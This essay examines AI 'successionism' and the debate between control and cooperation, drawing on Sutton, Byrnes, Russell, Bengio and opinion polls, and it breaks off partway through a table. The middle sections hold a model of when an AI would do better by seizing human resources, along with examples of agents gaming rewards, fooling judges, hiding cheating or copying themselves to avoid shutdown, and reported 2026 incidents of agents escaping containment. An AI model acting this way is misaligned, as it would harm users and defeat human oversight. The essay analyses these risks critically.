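Daniel Faggella thinks an AI should take over only if it is a worthy successor. Tech Policy Press quotes his definition, in which such an AI would have more "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and … moral value" than all of humanity put together, and people would gladly prefer that it control the government and decide the future path of life.

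A machine could meet the first three conditions without feeling anything. The fourth, moral value, is what a successionist has to prove, so a reader can't use it as a test without knowing what gives a mind moral value.

At the New York symposium, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch. If AIs could carry the flame much further and have experiences of bliss that people could never dream of, he asked, shouldn't people let them? But a torch can light another and keep burning, so the comparison doesn't show that AIs would have to replace people.

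In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander describes two futures. In the first, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, and have their own art, philosophy and political squabbles. In the second, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander could accept a future close enough to the first. He would look for consciousness, separate individuals instead of a hive mind, and an interest in art, science and philosophy. The paperclip machine would study physics because it helps make paperclips, but it would have no use for music.

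Happiness probably isn't all that most people value, since they would think a galaxy of machines in identical, motionless bliss a poor replacement for a civilisation. So it may matter whether happy machines have music, though nobody's life is worth less because they prefer thrillers to *Ulysses*.

Faggella's podcast guests have set different conditions. He subtitled his interview with the British cosmologist Martin Rees "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Consciousness alone is a weak condition, because mice are probably conscious and nobody proposes to step aside for them. According to The Trajectory, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks of the successor as a civilisation that grows wiser with the help of AI tools, a condition humanity could meet itself.

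### Why shouldn't the smartest be in charge?

Sutton asked on X why smarter AIs shouldn't also be more powerful. Shiller's argument is about a different issue, how well the successors would live. The issues differ because a machine could be highly intelligent without feeling anything, or very happy without being very intelligent.

Sutton's question implies that ability gives a right to rule. People do give power to capable people, just as patients choose a skilled surgeon, but her skill doesn't entitle her to operate on someone who refuses. In 1861 the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes, which few would now accept, and even he insisted that they must never have enough to outvote everyone else.

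Intelligence also does not guarantee that a being will use its power well, since a clever poisoner is more dangerous than a stupid one. It may not be enough for survival either. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* describes replacing all the world's ants with a new kind as intelligent as pigeons. The new ants lack the instincts to dig nests, leave trails to food and care for their young, so they soon die out. AI developers would probably notice if something so basic were missing, but the example shows that a being can be far better by one measure and still be worse overall.

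Sutton may mean that smarter beings would make better decisions for everybody. If so, people should judge AIs by what they do for everybody, and would have no reason to give power to a smarter AI that served only itself.

### Could the successors feel anything?

If AIs felt nothing, a galaxy full of them would contain no joy. Alexander thinks erasing consciousness from the universe might be a total loss.

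Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, is confident that present systems feel nothing. *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024) describes an AI tool as "dark inside". At a conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. "Aren't *we* more than that?" she asked. A machine can prove a theorem without caring about anything, so AI's later success on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations doesn't answer her question. Her objection is weaker against Shiller and Faggella, who are concerned with future minds and could agree with her about today's.

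In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, so computation may not be enough to produce it. He thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path, but that this would be more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing.

Living things, unlike ordinary computers, continually build and maintain themselves, which biologists call autopoiesis. Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* that he doesn't see why consciousness should require this, and that engineers could design fairly standard AI systems to do it anyway.

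Shiller argues briefly that artificial minds could be conscious. If neurons control everything a person does, and engineers can reproduce what neurons do, then a system with enough artificial neurons in the right structure would act just as a person does. He admits that this leaves open whether the system would feel anything, but thinks people would be under considerable pressure to believe that it would.

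This argument is most persuasive for a machine that copies a brain. It is less persuasive for a language model, which learned to talk about feelings from the writing of people who had them, and might talk the same way whether or not it had any itself. Nobody has a test that would settle whether it does. Shiller calls this kind of doubt very reasonable, but warns that a critic who relies on it alone would have to reconsider if the science of the mind improved.

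### Better by whose standard?

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) writes that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that it is better than being human, and questions whether it is. The answer depends largely on what "better" means.

A 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, criticizes some technologists for often calling complexity the source of all value. By one standard mathematical measure, random noise is the most complex thing possible, so they should value it most. If they chose entropy, a measure of disorder, they should prefer a thin cloud of gas.

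The essay also describes a stranger who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that have more of every quality its visitors can name. Readers found this unfair, because plastic plants would obviously be worse. One imagined a forest that really would be better, with climbable trees the size of redwoods, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes, and he would happily give up some poorer forests for it. This is a good reply, since people often improve things they love. But he wouldn't want it to replace every forest, because variety has value, so a successionist who thinks like him should want to keep some humans.

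In Vox, Sigal Samuel objects to the idea of a cosmic ranking. She writes that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is a strong reply to Sutton when he takes the point of view of the universe, but a weak one to Shiller, who compares how good lives are for the beings who live them. Conscious AIs would presumably be valuable to themselves too, so Samuel's point gives humans no advantage over them once they exist.

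The writer Erik Hoel argues in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* that a future's moral worth depends on whether we find it recognisably human. But a medieval monk would barely recognise modern Amsterdam, and its residents still matter. Hoel is more convincing when he warns that we become worse at judging civilisations the more they differ from our own. That should make people slower to condemn a future of AIs, and much slower to call it entirely good.

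Vallor's humanism allows people to change. Samuel quotes her calling traditional humanism, which finds value in a fixed set of human traits, "the naive version of humanism". Farming changed the shape of our jaws, but nobody thinks our ancestors should have refused to farm. Vallor objects to a standard that treats fast problem-solving as the whole of a mind and leaves out most of what people care about in each other.

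AIs could perhaps help find a better standard. An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defends handing decisions to AIs that would pursue whatever is good. Like Robin Hanson, it argues that human values will change anyway, and it adds that by default the future will probably fall far short of what it could be. It also proposes a deal in which current values govern the space around us and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Under this deal, people on earth wouldn't have to live by the AIs' standard. But somebody would still need a standard of their own to decide which AIs to trust with the question.

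### How much is waiting worth?

A rough calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose a human future is worth 100 units, and a future of AIs is worth 300 if they are conscious and nothing if they aren't. If there is a 50% chance that they are conscious, replacing humanity now is worth 150 on average, compared with 100 for keeping humans for good. On these figures, replacement looks better whenever the chance of consciousness is above one in three.

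But people can correct only one of the two possible mistakes. If they keep humans and later learn that AIs are conscious, they can still change their minds. If they replace humanity with AIs that feel nothing, nobody will be left to notice. Suppose scientists might one day develop a test for consciousness:

| Choice | Value if AIs would be conscious | Value if not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep humans for good | 100 | 100 | 100 |
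| Replace humans now | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Wait for a test that is right 80% of the time | 260 | 80 | 170 |

Waiting also has a cost, since happy AIs would start their lives later. Let *p* be the chance that AIs would be conscious, *V* the value of their future if they are, *H* the value of the human future, and *d* the share of future value that waiting loses. Waiting for a perfect test is better than replacing humanity now if:

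(1 − *d*) × (*pV* + (1 − *p*)*H*) > *pV*

With the figures above, this holds unless the delay loses at least a quarter of all future value. With the 80% test, the threshold is about 12% of that value.

A successionist could object that 300 is far too low. If the AI future were worth a million times as much as the human one, waiting for a perfect test would be worthwhile only if it lost less than about a millionth of the total. That might still allow a long delay. Dan Hendrycks estimates that each year of delay loses a few galaxies, so a century would lose a few hundred out of billions.

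The calculation is less helpful to someone who thinks nobody will ever be able to tell whether AIs are conscious, because waiting would not produce a test. But it also leaves out the risk that AIs will be conscious and miserable. If there is a 30% chance that their future is worth 300, a 20% chance that it is worth minus 300 and a 50% chance that they feel nothing, replacing humanity now is worth only 30 on average.

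The table also leaves out keeping humans and creating the AIs as well, which may be better than any of these options. With enough resources for both, this would be worth 400 if the AIs were conscious and happy and 100 if they felt nothing. At even odds, the average is 250, with no need to wait for a test, but this assumes that the AIs would leave people alone.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also recommends keeping options open, by delaying events that would commit civilisation to one path. It suggests, for example, making new arrangements for governing the world explicitly temporary. A handover to AI on such terms would be much less risky, provided people could really end it.

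### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

The calculation treats the end of humanity as a loss of 100 units that a good enough successor could make up. People don't usually think about one another this way. A landlord who made a family homeless because a happier family would enjoy the flat more would seriously wrong them. The case for replacing humanity is weaker than the landlord's, because the successors who would benefit don't exist yet.

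Alexander argues that the basic rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which species is superior. He asks whether it would have been racist for Native Americans to not want English colonists to wipe them out. He would be most willing to accept AIs that didn't replace people by force, and he thinks beings who planned to kill everyone would be less superior than they supposed.

This convincingly answers the view Musk attributes to Page, but Shiller also rejects force. His argument depends on people losing fairly little by being replaced. Many would consider it an enormous loss to have no human grandchildren, or to know that humanity was about to end. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that artificial beings who lived on after us could make our own lives more meaningful. That might reduce the loss for some people, but it would hardly console someone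 who wanted a human child.

Shiller also compares attachment to humanity with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. The comparison is fair when someone ignores a conscious AI's pain because it comes from a machine, but much less fair when someone merely declines to build a successor. Racism wrongs people who exist, and nobody can wrong an AI that is never built. Some philosophers would still regard the absence of the happy lives such AIs might have had as a great loss. The charge of speciesism would become more serious once conscious AIs existed, which is a reason to think carefully before building any.

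*Why I am not a successionist* defends attachment to humanity with a story about chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The writer would prefer a future with humanity's actual descendants even if it contained less total well-being. The story is less persuasive than it seems, because much of what is wrong with the outcome is that the llamas sterilise the chimps. If the chimps had freely decided to stop having young, many readers would find the ending sad but not unjust.

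Attachment alone is also a weak defence against AIs with attachments of their own. The LessWrong essay urges people to claim their slice of the universe and to pursue goals simply because they have them. One reader replied that AIs and the companies that build them could do the same. A mother's love for her daughter doesn't oblige strangers to love the girl. They mustn't harm her, but that would be true even if her mother didn't love her.

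## Is it safer to control AI or to cooperate with it?

If people and capable AIs are going to coexist, even for a while, something has to keep the AIs from doing harm. Most safety researchers want to control AIs' actions, or at least their goals. Richard Sutton thinks control is more dangerous than cooperation, and that people should cooperate with AIs as they do with one another.

At a conference in Edmonton, Richard Sutton cited calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power as examples of centralized control. He said that fear drives these calls and likened them to speech restrictions and tariffs, according to The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* summarises the "decentralized cooperation" he prefers as people or machines pursuing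 different goals to their mutual benefit.

A baker who wants money and a customer who wants bread can trade at a street market without agreeing about religion or politics. Sutton argued in Toronto that human and AI values don't need to match perfectly either. He later told an audience in Singapore that cooperation is "the source of all that is good in the world", NUS News reports.

His fear of central authorities is reasonable. Governments have often used a frightening enemy to justify powers they kept long after the enemy had gone. Inspectors with access to every large data centre could also learn a great deal about what everyone else was doing.

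Sutton compares controlling AI to controlling people, but the two aren't much alike. Speech restrictions silence people who have a right to speak. Safety requirements for AI companies are more like those for aircraft manufacturers, and few people see aircraft inspections as a step towards dictatorship. Sutton's comparison would be stronger if AIs turned out to be conscious, and it is already fairer for limits on computing power, which would restrict what people can do with their own machines.

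Markets also depend on some control. A baker can leave loaves on the counter partly because the police would arrest a thief. Countries trade without a world government, but they can respond to a broken agreement with sanctions or, at worst, military force.

### When does cooperation pay?

Two parties who don't care about each other may still cooperate if both do better that way. Trade gives each a reason to keep the other in business. Repeated dealings also discourage cheating. A supplier who could make £30,000 by cheating a customer worth £10,000 a year would lose money overall if the customer would otherwise have stayed for more than three years. Cooperation is also safer when the parties are about equally strong, because neither can count on winning a fight.

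A simple model shows how an AI's incentives could change as it becomes more powerful. Suppose the AI produces *A* each year from its own resources and gains another *g* by trading with people. It could instead try to seize what people own, with a chance *q* of success. If it succeeds, it loses the trade but gets *R* a year from the resources it has taken. If it fails, people switch it off and it gets nothing. An AI that cares only about its own output does better by trading when:

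*A* + *g* > *q* × (*A* + *R*)

| Stage | *A* | *g* | *R* | *q* | Trade | Seize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI needs people to run the power stations | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10% | 30 | 4 |
| The two sides are about equal | 50 | 20 | 50 | 50% | 70 | 50 |
| The AI no longer needs people | 100 | 1 | 50 | 99% | 101 | 148.5 |
| The AI also has most of the solar system | 10,000 | 1 | 50 | 99% | 10,001 | 9,949.5 |

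The AI's goals are the same in every row. It cooperates in the first two because it has at least an even chance of losing a fight and would give up the benefits of trade. In the third it has little to lose, and the prospect of future dealings no longer protects people, because a successful takeover would end them.

In the third row, the AI would still do better by seizing even if people made themselves useful enough to raise the gains from trade from 1 back to 20. If people could cut the AI's chance of winning below about 67%, it would do better by trading, even though they had almost nothing to sell. On these figures, being able to resist matters more than being useful, which supports the case for control.

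The fourth row is more encouraging. It supports Jürgen Schmidhuber's view that AIs with the resources of space would have little reason to fight over the earth. Such an AI would risk everything for the earth only if it were more than 99.5% sure of winning. But this protects people only while they still have some chance of winning.

The model also supports part of Sutton's warning about fear. If the AI in the second row expects a 40% chance that nervous humans will switch it off even if it behaves well, trading is worth only 42 to it on average, compared with 50 for fighting. Threatening an AI that already wants to survive could therefore start the conflict that people were trying to prevent. They would do better to ensure that it never wants to survive at their expense, but that is alignment, which requires some control over its goals.

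Sutton told Patel that power will pass to the most intelligent beings. That forecast is also awkward for Sutton's own politics, because if it is right, the rough equality in the second row won't last.

### Trade, law and Liron Shapira's reply

In a reply to Sutton's 2024 interview on The Trajectory, Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, dismissed its case against extinction fears as simplistic. In a debate with the exercise scientist Mike Israetel, Shapira distinguished whether AI could destroy humanity from whether it would. Sutton's hopes for cooperation concern only whether it would. If AI could destroy humanity, people are relying entirely on the AIs' motives.

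Shapira and Israetel also discussed whether morality is just game theory, and whether Ricardo's law would give AI a reason to keep people around. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from employing him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend operating. For the same reason, a superintelligence might find something worth buying from people.

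But Ricardo's law doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still do some useful work, but often not enough to pay for its hay. The law also compares only trading with not trading, but an AI might have a third option, which is to take people's land. In the model, the law guarantees at most that *g* is a little above zero.

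Sutton could make a better argument based on law. If there were many AIs of similar strength, they would want rules to protect their property from one another. An AI that robbed humans would weaken those rules and might alarm the others. Rich people have similar reasons to respect the savings of pensioners who couldn't defend themselves.

But the strong can make rules that exclude the weak. In 1494 Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the newly found lands outside Europe between them. The two kingdoms largely avoided fighting each other over these lands, but the people who lived there had no say. AIs might cooperate just as well with one another and still treat the earth as theirs to divide.

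### Have smarter beings exterminated less smart ones?

According to Rifat, Blaise Agüera y Arcas said in Toronto that there were "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed.

Taken literally, this is false. In 1741 the naturalist Georg Steller described a huge, slow sea cow that lived in the North Pacific, and within about 27 years hunters had killed them all. Humans also wiped out the moa of New Zealand, the great auk and the passenger pigeon.

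Agüera y Arcas might answer that nobody set out to exterminate these animals, though that isn't always true. From 1888 to 1909, the government of Tasmania paid a bounty for every dead thylacine, a striped marsupial that farmers blamed for killing sheep. The last known one died in a zoo in 1936. But most extinctions were side effects of hunting, farming or the rats that came on ships, and people fear something similar from AI. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said he expects AI to take over and cause human extinction by default because it could pursue its goals better without us, not because it would hate us.

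He may instead have been thinking of conflicts between human groups. Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who criticised the paper Sutton wrote with David Silver, uses one such conflict as a counterexample. Byrnes writes that Europeans and Native Americans could both have benefited from trade, but Europeans gained more by killing or enslaving Native Americans and taking their land. The newcomers often later broke their treaties with Native Americans who had helped them.

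Europeans had guns and ocean-going ships, and they brought diseases that killed far more of the people they conquered than the guns did. They weren't more intelligent than those people, so Agüera y Arcas could rightly say that this isn't a case of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But a large difference in power was enough here, and people fear superintelligence because of the power it would have.

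Humans have left most species alive and now spend money to protect some of them, which is somewhat reassuring. But humans are the only example of a species far more intelligent than all the others, so nobody can infer much from their record about what a second such species would do.

Byrnes sees a more hopeful precedent in how working adults treat their pets and their frail, retired parents. The adults could band together to kill them and take their belongings, but they don't, because they like having them around. He thinks AIs could outdo people at everything and still make the world pleasant for them, if the AIs cared about people. This kind of peace would hold in the third row of the table, where trade fails.

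### How would Sutton's agents get their goals?

Whether AIs would care about people depends on how engineers build them. Sutton told his Singapore audience that people should change the world AIs live in instead of changing the AIs, because an AI raised where cooperation isn't rational won't cooperate. His technical work describes in more detail how an AI would acquire its goals.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to the way companies usually train language models, in which a human expert judges an answer before anyone has tried it. An expert who judged a cake recipe by reading it, for example, would mark down an odd recipe that makes a wonderful cake. Silver and Sutton want the reward to come from what happens when someone tries the answer, such as whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty. Agents that learn from these signals, which they call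 grounded, could discover things that no expert knows.

An agent that pursued one measurement alone would be hard to direct, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts to the user. If a user asked an agent to improve their fitness, a neural network would combine measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into one number, which the agent would learn to raise. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use these reports to change how it combines the measurements, gradually correcting what the agent pursues.

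They expect this to help with safety. They suggest that if an agent began to behave like the paperclip machine, the system could detect people's concern and change the reward before the agent used up the earth. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits a loophole.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own for months give people fewer chances to step in, that agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to understand, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

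They also hope that the slowness of the physical world will slow AI down, since even an AI that designs drugs has to wait for the trials. This is true in medicine, but an AI hardly has to wait for the physical world when it improves at mathematics or programming by having a program check its work. One of their own examples, the mathematical system AlphaProof, started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more in this way.

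### Why Steven Byrnes thinks this won't work

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful AIs will probably learn from experience, but he objects that every reward they suggest would lead a capable enough agent to do something terrible.

The fitness agent gets its reward from the step counter, not from the user's fitness, so it could take the counter off the user's wrist and attach it to a paint shaker. It could also drug the user to make them sleep more, or force them to exercise by threatening to kill them. An agent with the goal of teaching someone Spanish over five years could steal money to bribe the examiner.

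Suppose the fitness reward starts with one point for every thousand steps and one for every hour of sleep. On an honest day the user walks 8,000 steps and sleeps for seven hours. With the paint shaker, the counter records 100,000 steps and the user still sleeps for seven hours. A drugged user takes no steps and sleeps for sixteen. When the user complains about the shaker, the system reduces the weight it gives to steps:

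| Points per thousand steps | Honest day | Paint shaker | Drugged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 107 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 17 | 16 |
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 16 |

The shaker beats real exercise at any weight above zero. At zero, the agent has no reason to encourage walking, and it does best by drugging the user. The system can try other weights or add a hundred more measurements, but Byrnes thinks every combination would be dangerous, and he compares choosing between them to choosing a spot in a snake pit.

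If the user's complaints counted directly against the agent, as Silver and Sutton intend, the agent would have a reason to prevent complaints, and frightening the user might be easier than pleasing them. Engineers could also let a language model judge whether the agent had done what the user meant. This would rule out the paint shaker, since any good language model would not classify it as exercise. Byrnes argues that adding a second learning system would only change how the agent cheats, because the agent could learn to fool the judge. In his follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2*, he also doubts that using AIs to help supervise other AIs would be enough for agents of this kind.

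Silver and Sutton would probably say that people could catch and correct such cheating as it happened. Engineers already train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves and change the reward. Byrnes expects this method to keep working, and to make companies a lot of money, until an agent can plan well enough to anticipate that its programmers will switch it off if they see it cheating. Such an agent would hide the cheating, or copy itself somewhere else first.

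He responds similarly to Sutton's hope of bringing AIs up in a cooperative world. An AI that watches a man queue for ice cream would learn that people who queue get ice cream, but it wouldn't learn to want to queue. Most humans feel some pull to queue like everyone else because they have social instincts. An AI without these instincts may cooperate in the 95% of situations where cooperating benefits it and betray people in the other 5%, which could include a chance to take over.

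Byrnes goes further and says that if an agent of this kind seemed nice, it would almost certainly be pretending. This is too confident, since nobody has built such an agent and training might give it some decent habits that last. Byrnes grants that today's language models are different, because they get much of their behaviour from human writing. But Sutton regards learning from human writing as a dead end, so he can't rely on it to make his agents kind.

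A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that companies may have to solve this kind of cheating anyway to build very capable AI. Customers won't pay for a fitness agent that shakes the step counter, so companies have a strong reason to stop the cheating that customers notice. They have much less reason to worry about an agent that behaves well while weak but would behave badly once strong.

Byrnes doesn't think the problem is impossible, because some very clever people are also kind, so there must be some way for a mind that learns from rewards to end up kind too. He works on finding it and says that neither he nor anyone else has a plan yet.

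The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same complaint about AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly, and proposes machines that are uncertain what the true objective is. A fitness agent with this uncertainty would have a reason to ask before trying anything drastic. It would also have a reason to let the user switch it off, because the user's wish to do so would be evidence that it had misunderstood. This is in some ways a compromise between control and cooperation. It works less well as the agent becomes more certain of the objective, particularly if the agent is wrong.

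### The incidents of 2026

By 2026 companies were selling AI agents that learned partly from rewards, and some of these agents misbehaved seriously. Bengio's September 2026 article *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection. Others coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks.

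The first kind of incident is close to what Byrnes predicted, although these agents weren't the sort that Sutton wants to build. Byrnes had been more optimistic about them. In a 2025 comment, he called the dishonesty of that year's models a minor problem that he expected large companies to fix very soon without any new ideas, but they evidently hadn't. If companies struggle to remove cheating from models that learned most of their behaviour from people, they may find it even harder with agents that didn't.

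Sutton could reply that these agents were already under their makers' control and that this control failed. He could add that people gave them tasks that rewarded cheating, which fits his view that people are to blame for the dangers of AI. This may well be true, but the remedy would be to design better tasks and rewards, which alignment researchers are trying to do.

The coordinated attacks are a more direct problem for Sutton, because the agents were cooperating. Each did its part without a central authority, and the people they attacked gained nothing. Decentralised cooperation is good for those who take part, so he needs some reason to expect AIs to include humans.

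None of this shows that AIs want to overthrow anybody. People discovered and investigated these incidents, so human oversight still works at least some of the time. It is harder to know how often it works, since agents that avoided detection wouldn't appear in anyone's account.

### Can control be decentralised?

Sutton usually presents control and decentralisation as opposites, but many countries combine them. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) credits the United States' 250-year survival to checks and balances, not to the virtue of its presidents. The essay applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that developers should train models to behave well but that nobody should rely on a model's personality in place of the democratic process. It also warns that centralised means may not lead to a decentralised future, much as violent revolutions often end in authoritarian regimes.

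Sutton would agree with the warning. He co-founded an institute, Openmind, that will publish all its research so that no country can control it. Publishing research spreads power, but careless and malicious people gain some of it too, and it gives no one power over the AIs themselves. Under checks and balances, a court could order a company to switch off a dangerous system, and rival companies and journalists could help find out whether the company had complied.

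Such a system needs several centres of power that can restrain one another. Kokotajlo doubts there will be many. He expects a handful of superintelligent systems to control armies of robots and the information people see. He therefore wants countries to agree on limits, check one another's hardware and decide democratically what values those few systems should have. He gives humanity a 25–30% chance of doing this.

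## Who has the right to decide on succession?

Kokotajlo's plan requires people to decide together what the most powerful AIs should value. Richard Sutton doubts that anyone has the right to make such a decision. He asked Patel how much control "a particular species on a particular planet" should have over the future. He thinks people who demand safety are largely demanding that control. Someone who insists that AIs must never displace humans is claiming a say over what happens in ten thousand years, perhaps in other solar systems. Sutton expects that other people will want that say for themselves and that conflict will follow.

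He has a point. Since 1682, English courts have stopped landowners from tying up their estates forever, because the living have a better claim to the land than the dead. People who bound all their descendants to one idea of a good future would be imposing a similar restriction on a far larger scale.

Building an AI successor would bind later generations more tightly than keeping human control would. If people keep control now, later generations could still hand over to AIs, but they couldn't undo a permanent takeover. A worldwide ban would also close off an option, but governments could repeal it. Anyone who objects to deciding the future for later generations should prefer the choice that is easier to undo.

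Sutton would rather people concentrated on their own lives and families, but a family killed by AIs would have no control over its life. People can object to that without claiming a right to control the universe. Sutton's argument works against people who want to dictate what happens in other galaxies, but most critics of succession are asking for much less.

He also argues that most people never had much influence over bombs or governments anyway. Hardly anyone had a say in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but everyone would have had good reason to object if it had led to nuclear war. If people have too little influence over decisions that could kill them, the usual remedy is to give them more influence.

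A few developers currently have most of the influence. Qureshi reports an argument by an observer of Silicon Valley that, because so few people can build the most advanced AI, their personal beliefs could settle decisions for a whole civilisation. Sutton's advice not to impose one's own future on others applies most to these developers.

### Stuart Russell's vote and Yoshua Bengio's crime

Stuart Russell raised the question of authority in passing in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to other safety researchers. He said that some people argue the planet would be better off with intelligent AI systems and no human beings, and responded, "I disagree, we could take a vote on that."

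Russell didn't elaborate or say who would vote. When Hugo de Garis put a similar question to his lecture audiences, about half usually said yes, so the result could depend heavily on who voted. But Russell's joke contains a serious objection, that successionists are proposing something for everybody that hardly anybody has agreed to.

Responding to Larry Page and Sutton, Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that what they want is "playing dice" with humanity's future. He thinks it should be a crime, as human cloning is in many countries. His objection doesn't depend on succession turning out badly, since a gambler who bets his neighbour's house wrongs the neighbour even if the odds are good and he wins.

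He was particularly afraid of machines that pursue their own goals instead of people's. A successionist who intended to build only a worthy successor would still be gambling everyone else's life on her own ability to recognise one.

Bengio and Russell have endorsed the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which warns of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The list of endorsers published with the institute's *New Poll* (2026) also includes political opponents Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama.

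### What would count as consent?

Sutton partly accepts this objection, since he wants change to be voluntary, but he didn't explain to Patel how anyone would know whether it was.

In medicine, consent to surgery requires that a patient understand roughly what the surgeon will do, be free to refuse, and be able to change her mind until the anaesthetic takes effect. Succession would fail the first condition, because nobody can say what a superintelligence would do once it was in charge. If the takeover were permanent, people also couldn't change their minds afterwards.

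Requiring every person to agree would in practice rule out replacement. Even if only one person in ten thousand refused, that would be 800,000 people. About two billion people are children under fifteen, who are too young to consent for themselves. Their parents can consent to an operation that will help them, but not to their deaths.

A majority is easier to get, but it can't agree to just anything on a minority's behalf. If 60% of a village votes for a new road, the other 40% have to help pay for it, but the vote doesn't allow the builders to kill them. A clear "no" in Russell's vote would therefore be a good reason to stop, while a "yes" would permit at most a succession that left the people who voted against it alive and free.

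The timing of a vote would matter too. People would know far more about superintelligent AIs after somebody had built them, but by then the AIs could campaign, and an AI more persuasive than any human might get almost anyone to agree to almost anything. Russell warned in the same talk about machines that satisfy people's preferences by manipulating them, which he said politicians already do.

Merger is easier to reconcile with Sutton's condition, because a person can copy their mind into a computer without displacing their neighbour, although later events could still displace the neighbour.

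### Could anyone refuse?

People can freely refuse something only if they can live decently afterwards. The Amish don't own cars and do well because American law protects their farms and outsiders buy what they make. People who refused to merge with AI would need similar protection from minds much more capable than their own, which might have no use for anything they made. Ben Goertzel promises in his manifesto that people could choose to stay human, but nobody today can guarantee what those minds would do.

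The pressure could also be much milder. A clerk who refuses an implant might lose her job to one who accepts it, much as a driver without a smartphone can't pay for parking in some towns. Nobody would have forced her to get the implant, but if every employer wanted its staff to have one, her choice wouldn't be very voluntary.

Competition between developers makes refusal harder still. Suppose there are *n* companies able to build a successor, and each has a probability *p* of going ahead whatever the others do. Then:

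chance that somebody builds it = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* at 10%, the result depends mostly on how many companies there are:

| Companies able to build a successor | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

If nine companies refuse and the tenth goes ahead, the tenth has decided for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The risk that one goes ahead may be higher than it first appears, because a company that expects a rival to do so has less reason to hold back. The financial incentive is also enormous. Russell estimated that human-level AI would be worth at least 15 quadrillion dollars, and said that every step towards it makes it harder to stop.

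If change has to be voluntary, somebody must be able to stop a company that goes ahead without anyone's agreement. Otherwise, succession would be voluntary only for the company that builds the successor. This is awkward for Sutton, who distrusts the authorities that could stop it. The authority needn't be a world government, since countries have restrained dangerous technologies without one.

### What do the polls show?

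Pollsters have asked about superintelligence and human control more often than about succession itself. The most detailed results come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm first described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks, and told them that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Then 64% said that nobody should develop it, either ever (30%) or until it was proven safe and controllable. Another 16% were happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

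The Future of Life Institute, which released the results, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. It quoted its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to cover everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, including people who were unsure or content to leave the matter to business. The 64% is a fairer measure of opposition.

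Even careful questions can confuse people. In the same poll, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called it a bad reason. It's unlikely that nearly a quarter of Americans don't mind extinction. Many of the 23% probably meant that extinction would be bad.

In February 2026 the institute asked voters to choose between two visions of AI. In the first, AI serves people and does not replace them; 80% preferred it, and 10% preferred the second. But the first vision also included privacy, protection for children and holding companies to account, while the second was about moving fast and avoiding heavy rules, so a successionist who cared about privacy might have picked the first. The institute's separate question about prohibiting superintelligence is better evidence.

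Other pollsters got broadly similar results in 2026. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a second Bryson Gillette poll, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including persuasion. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a survey that also found eight in ten adults want the government to make human control of AI a priority. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about human survival in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the AI Policy Institute asked about off switches in *The AI Safety Majority*.

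| Source | When | Sample (all US) | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% only once proven safe and controllable, or never |
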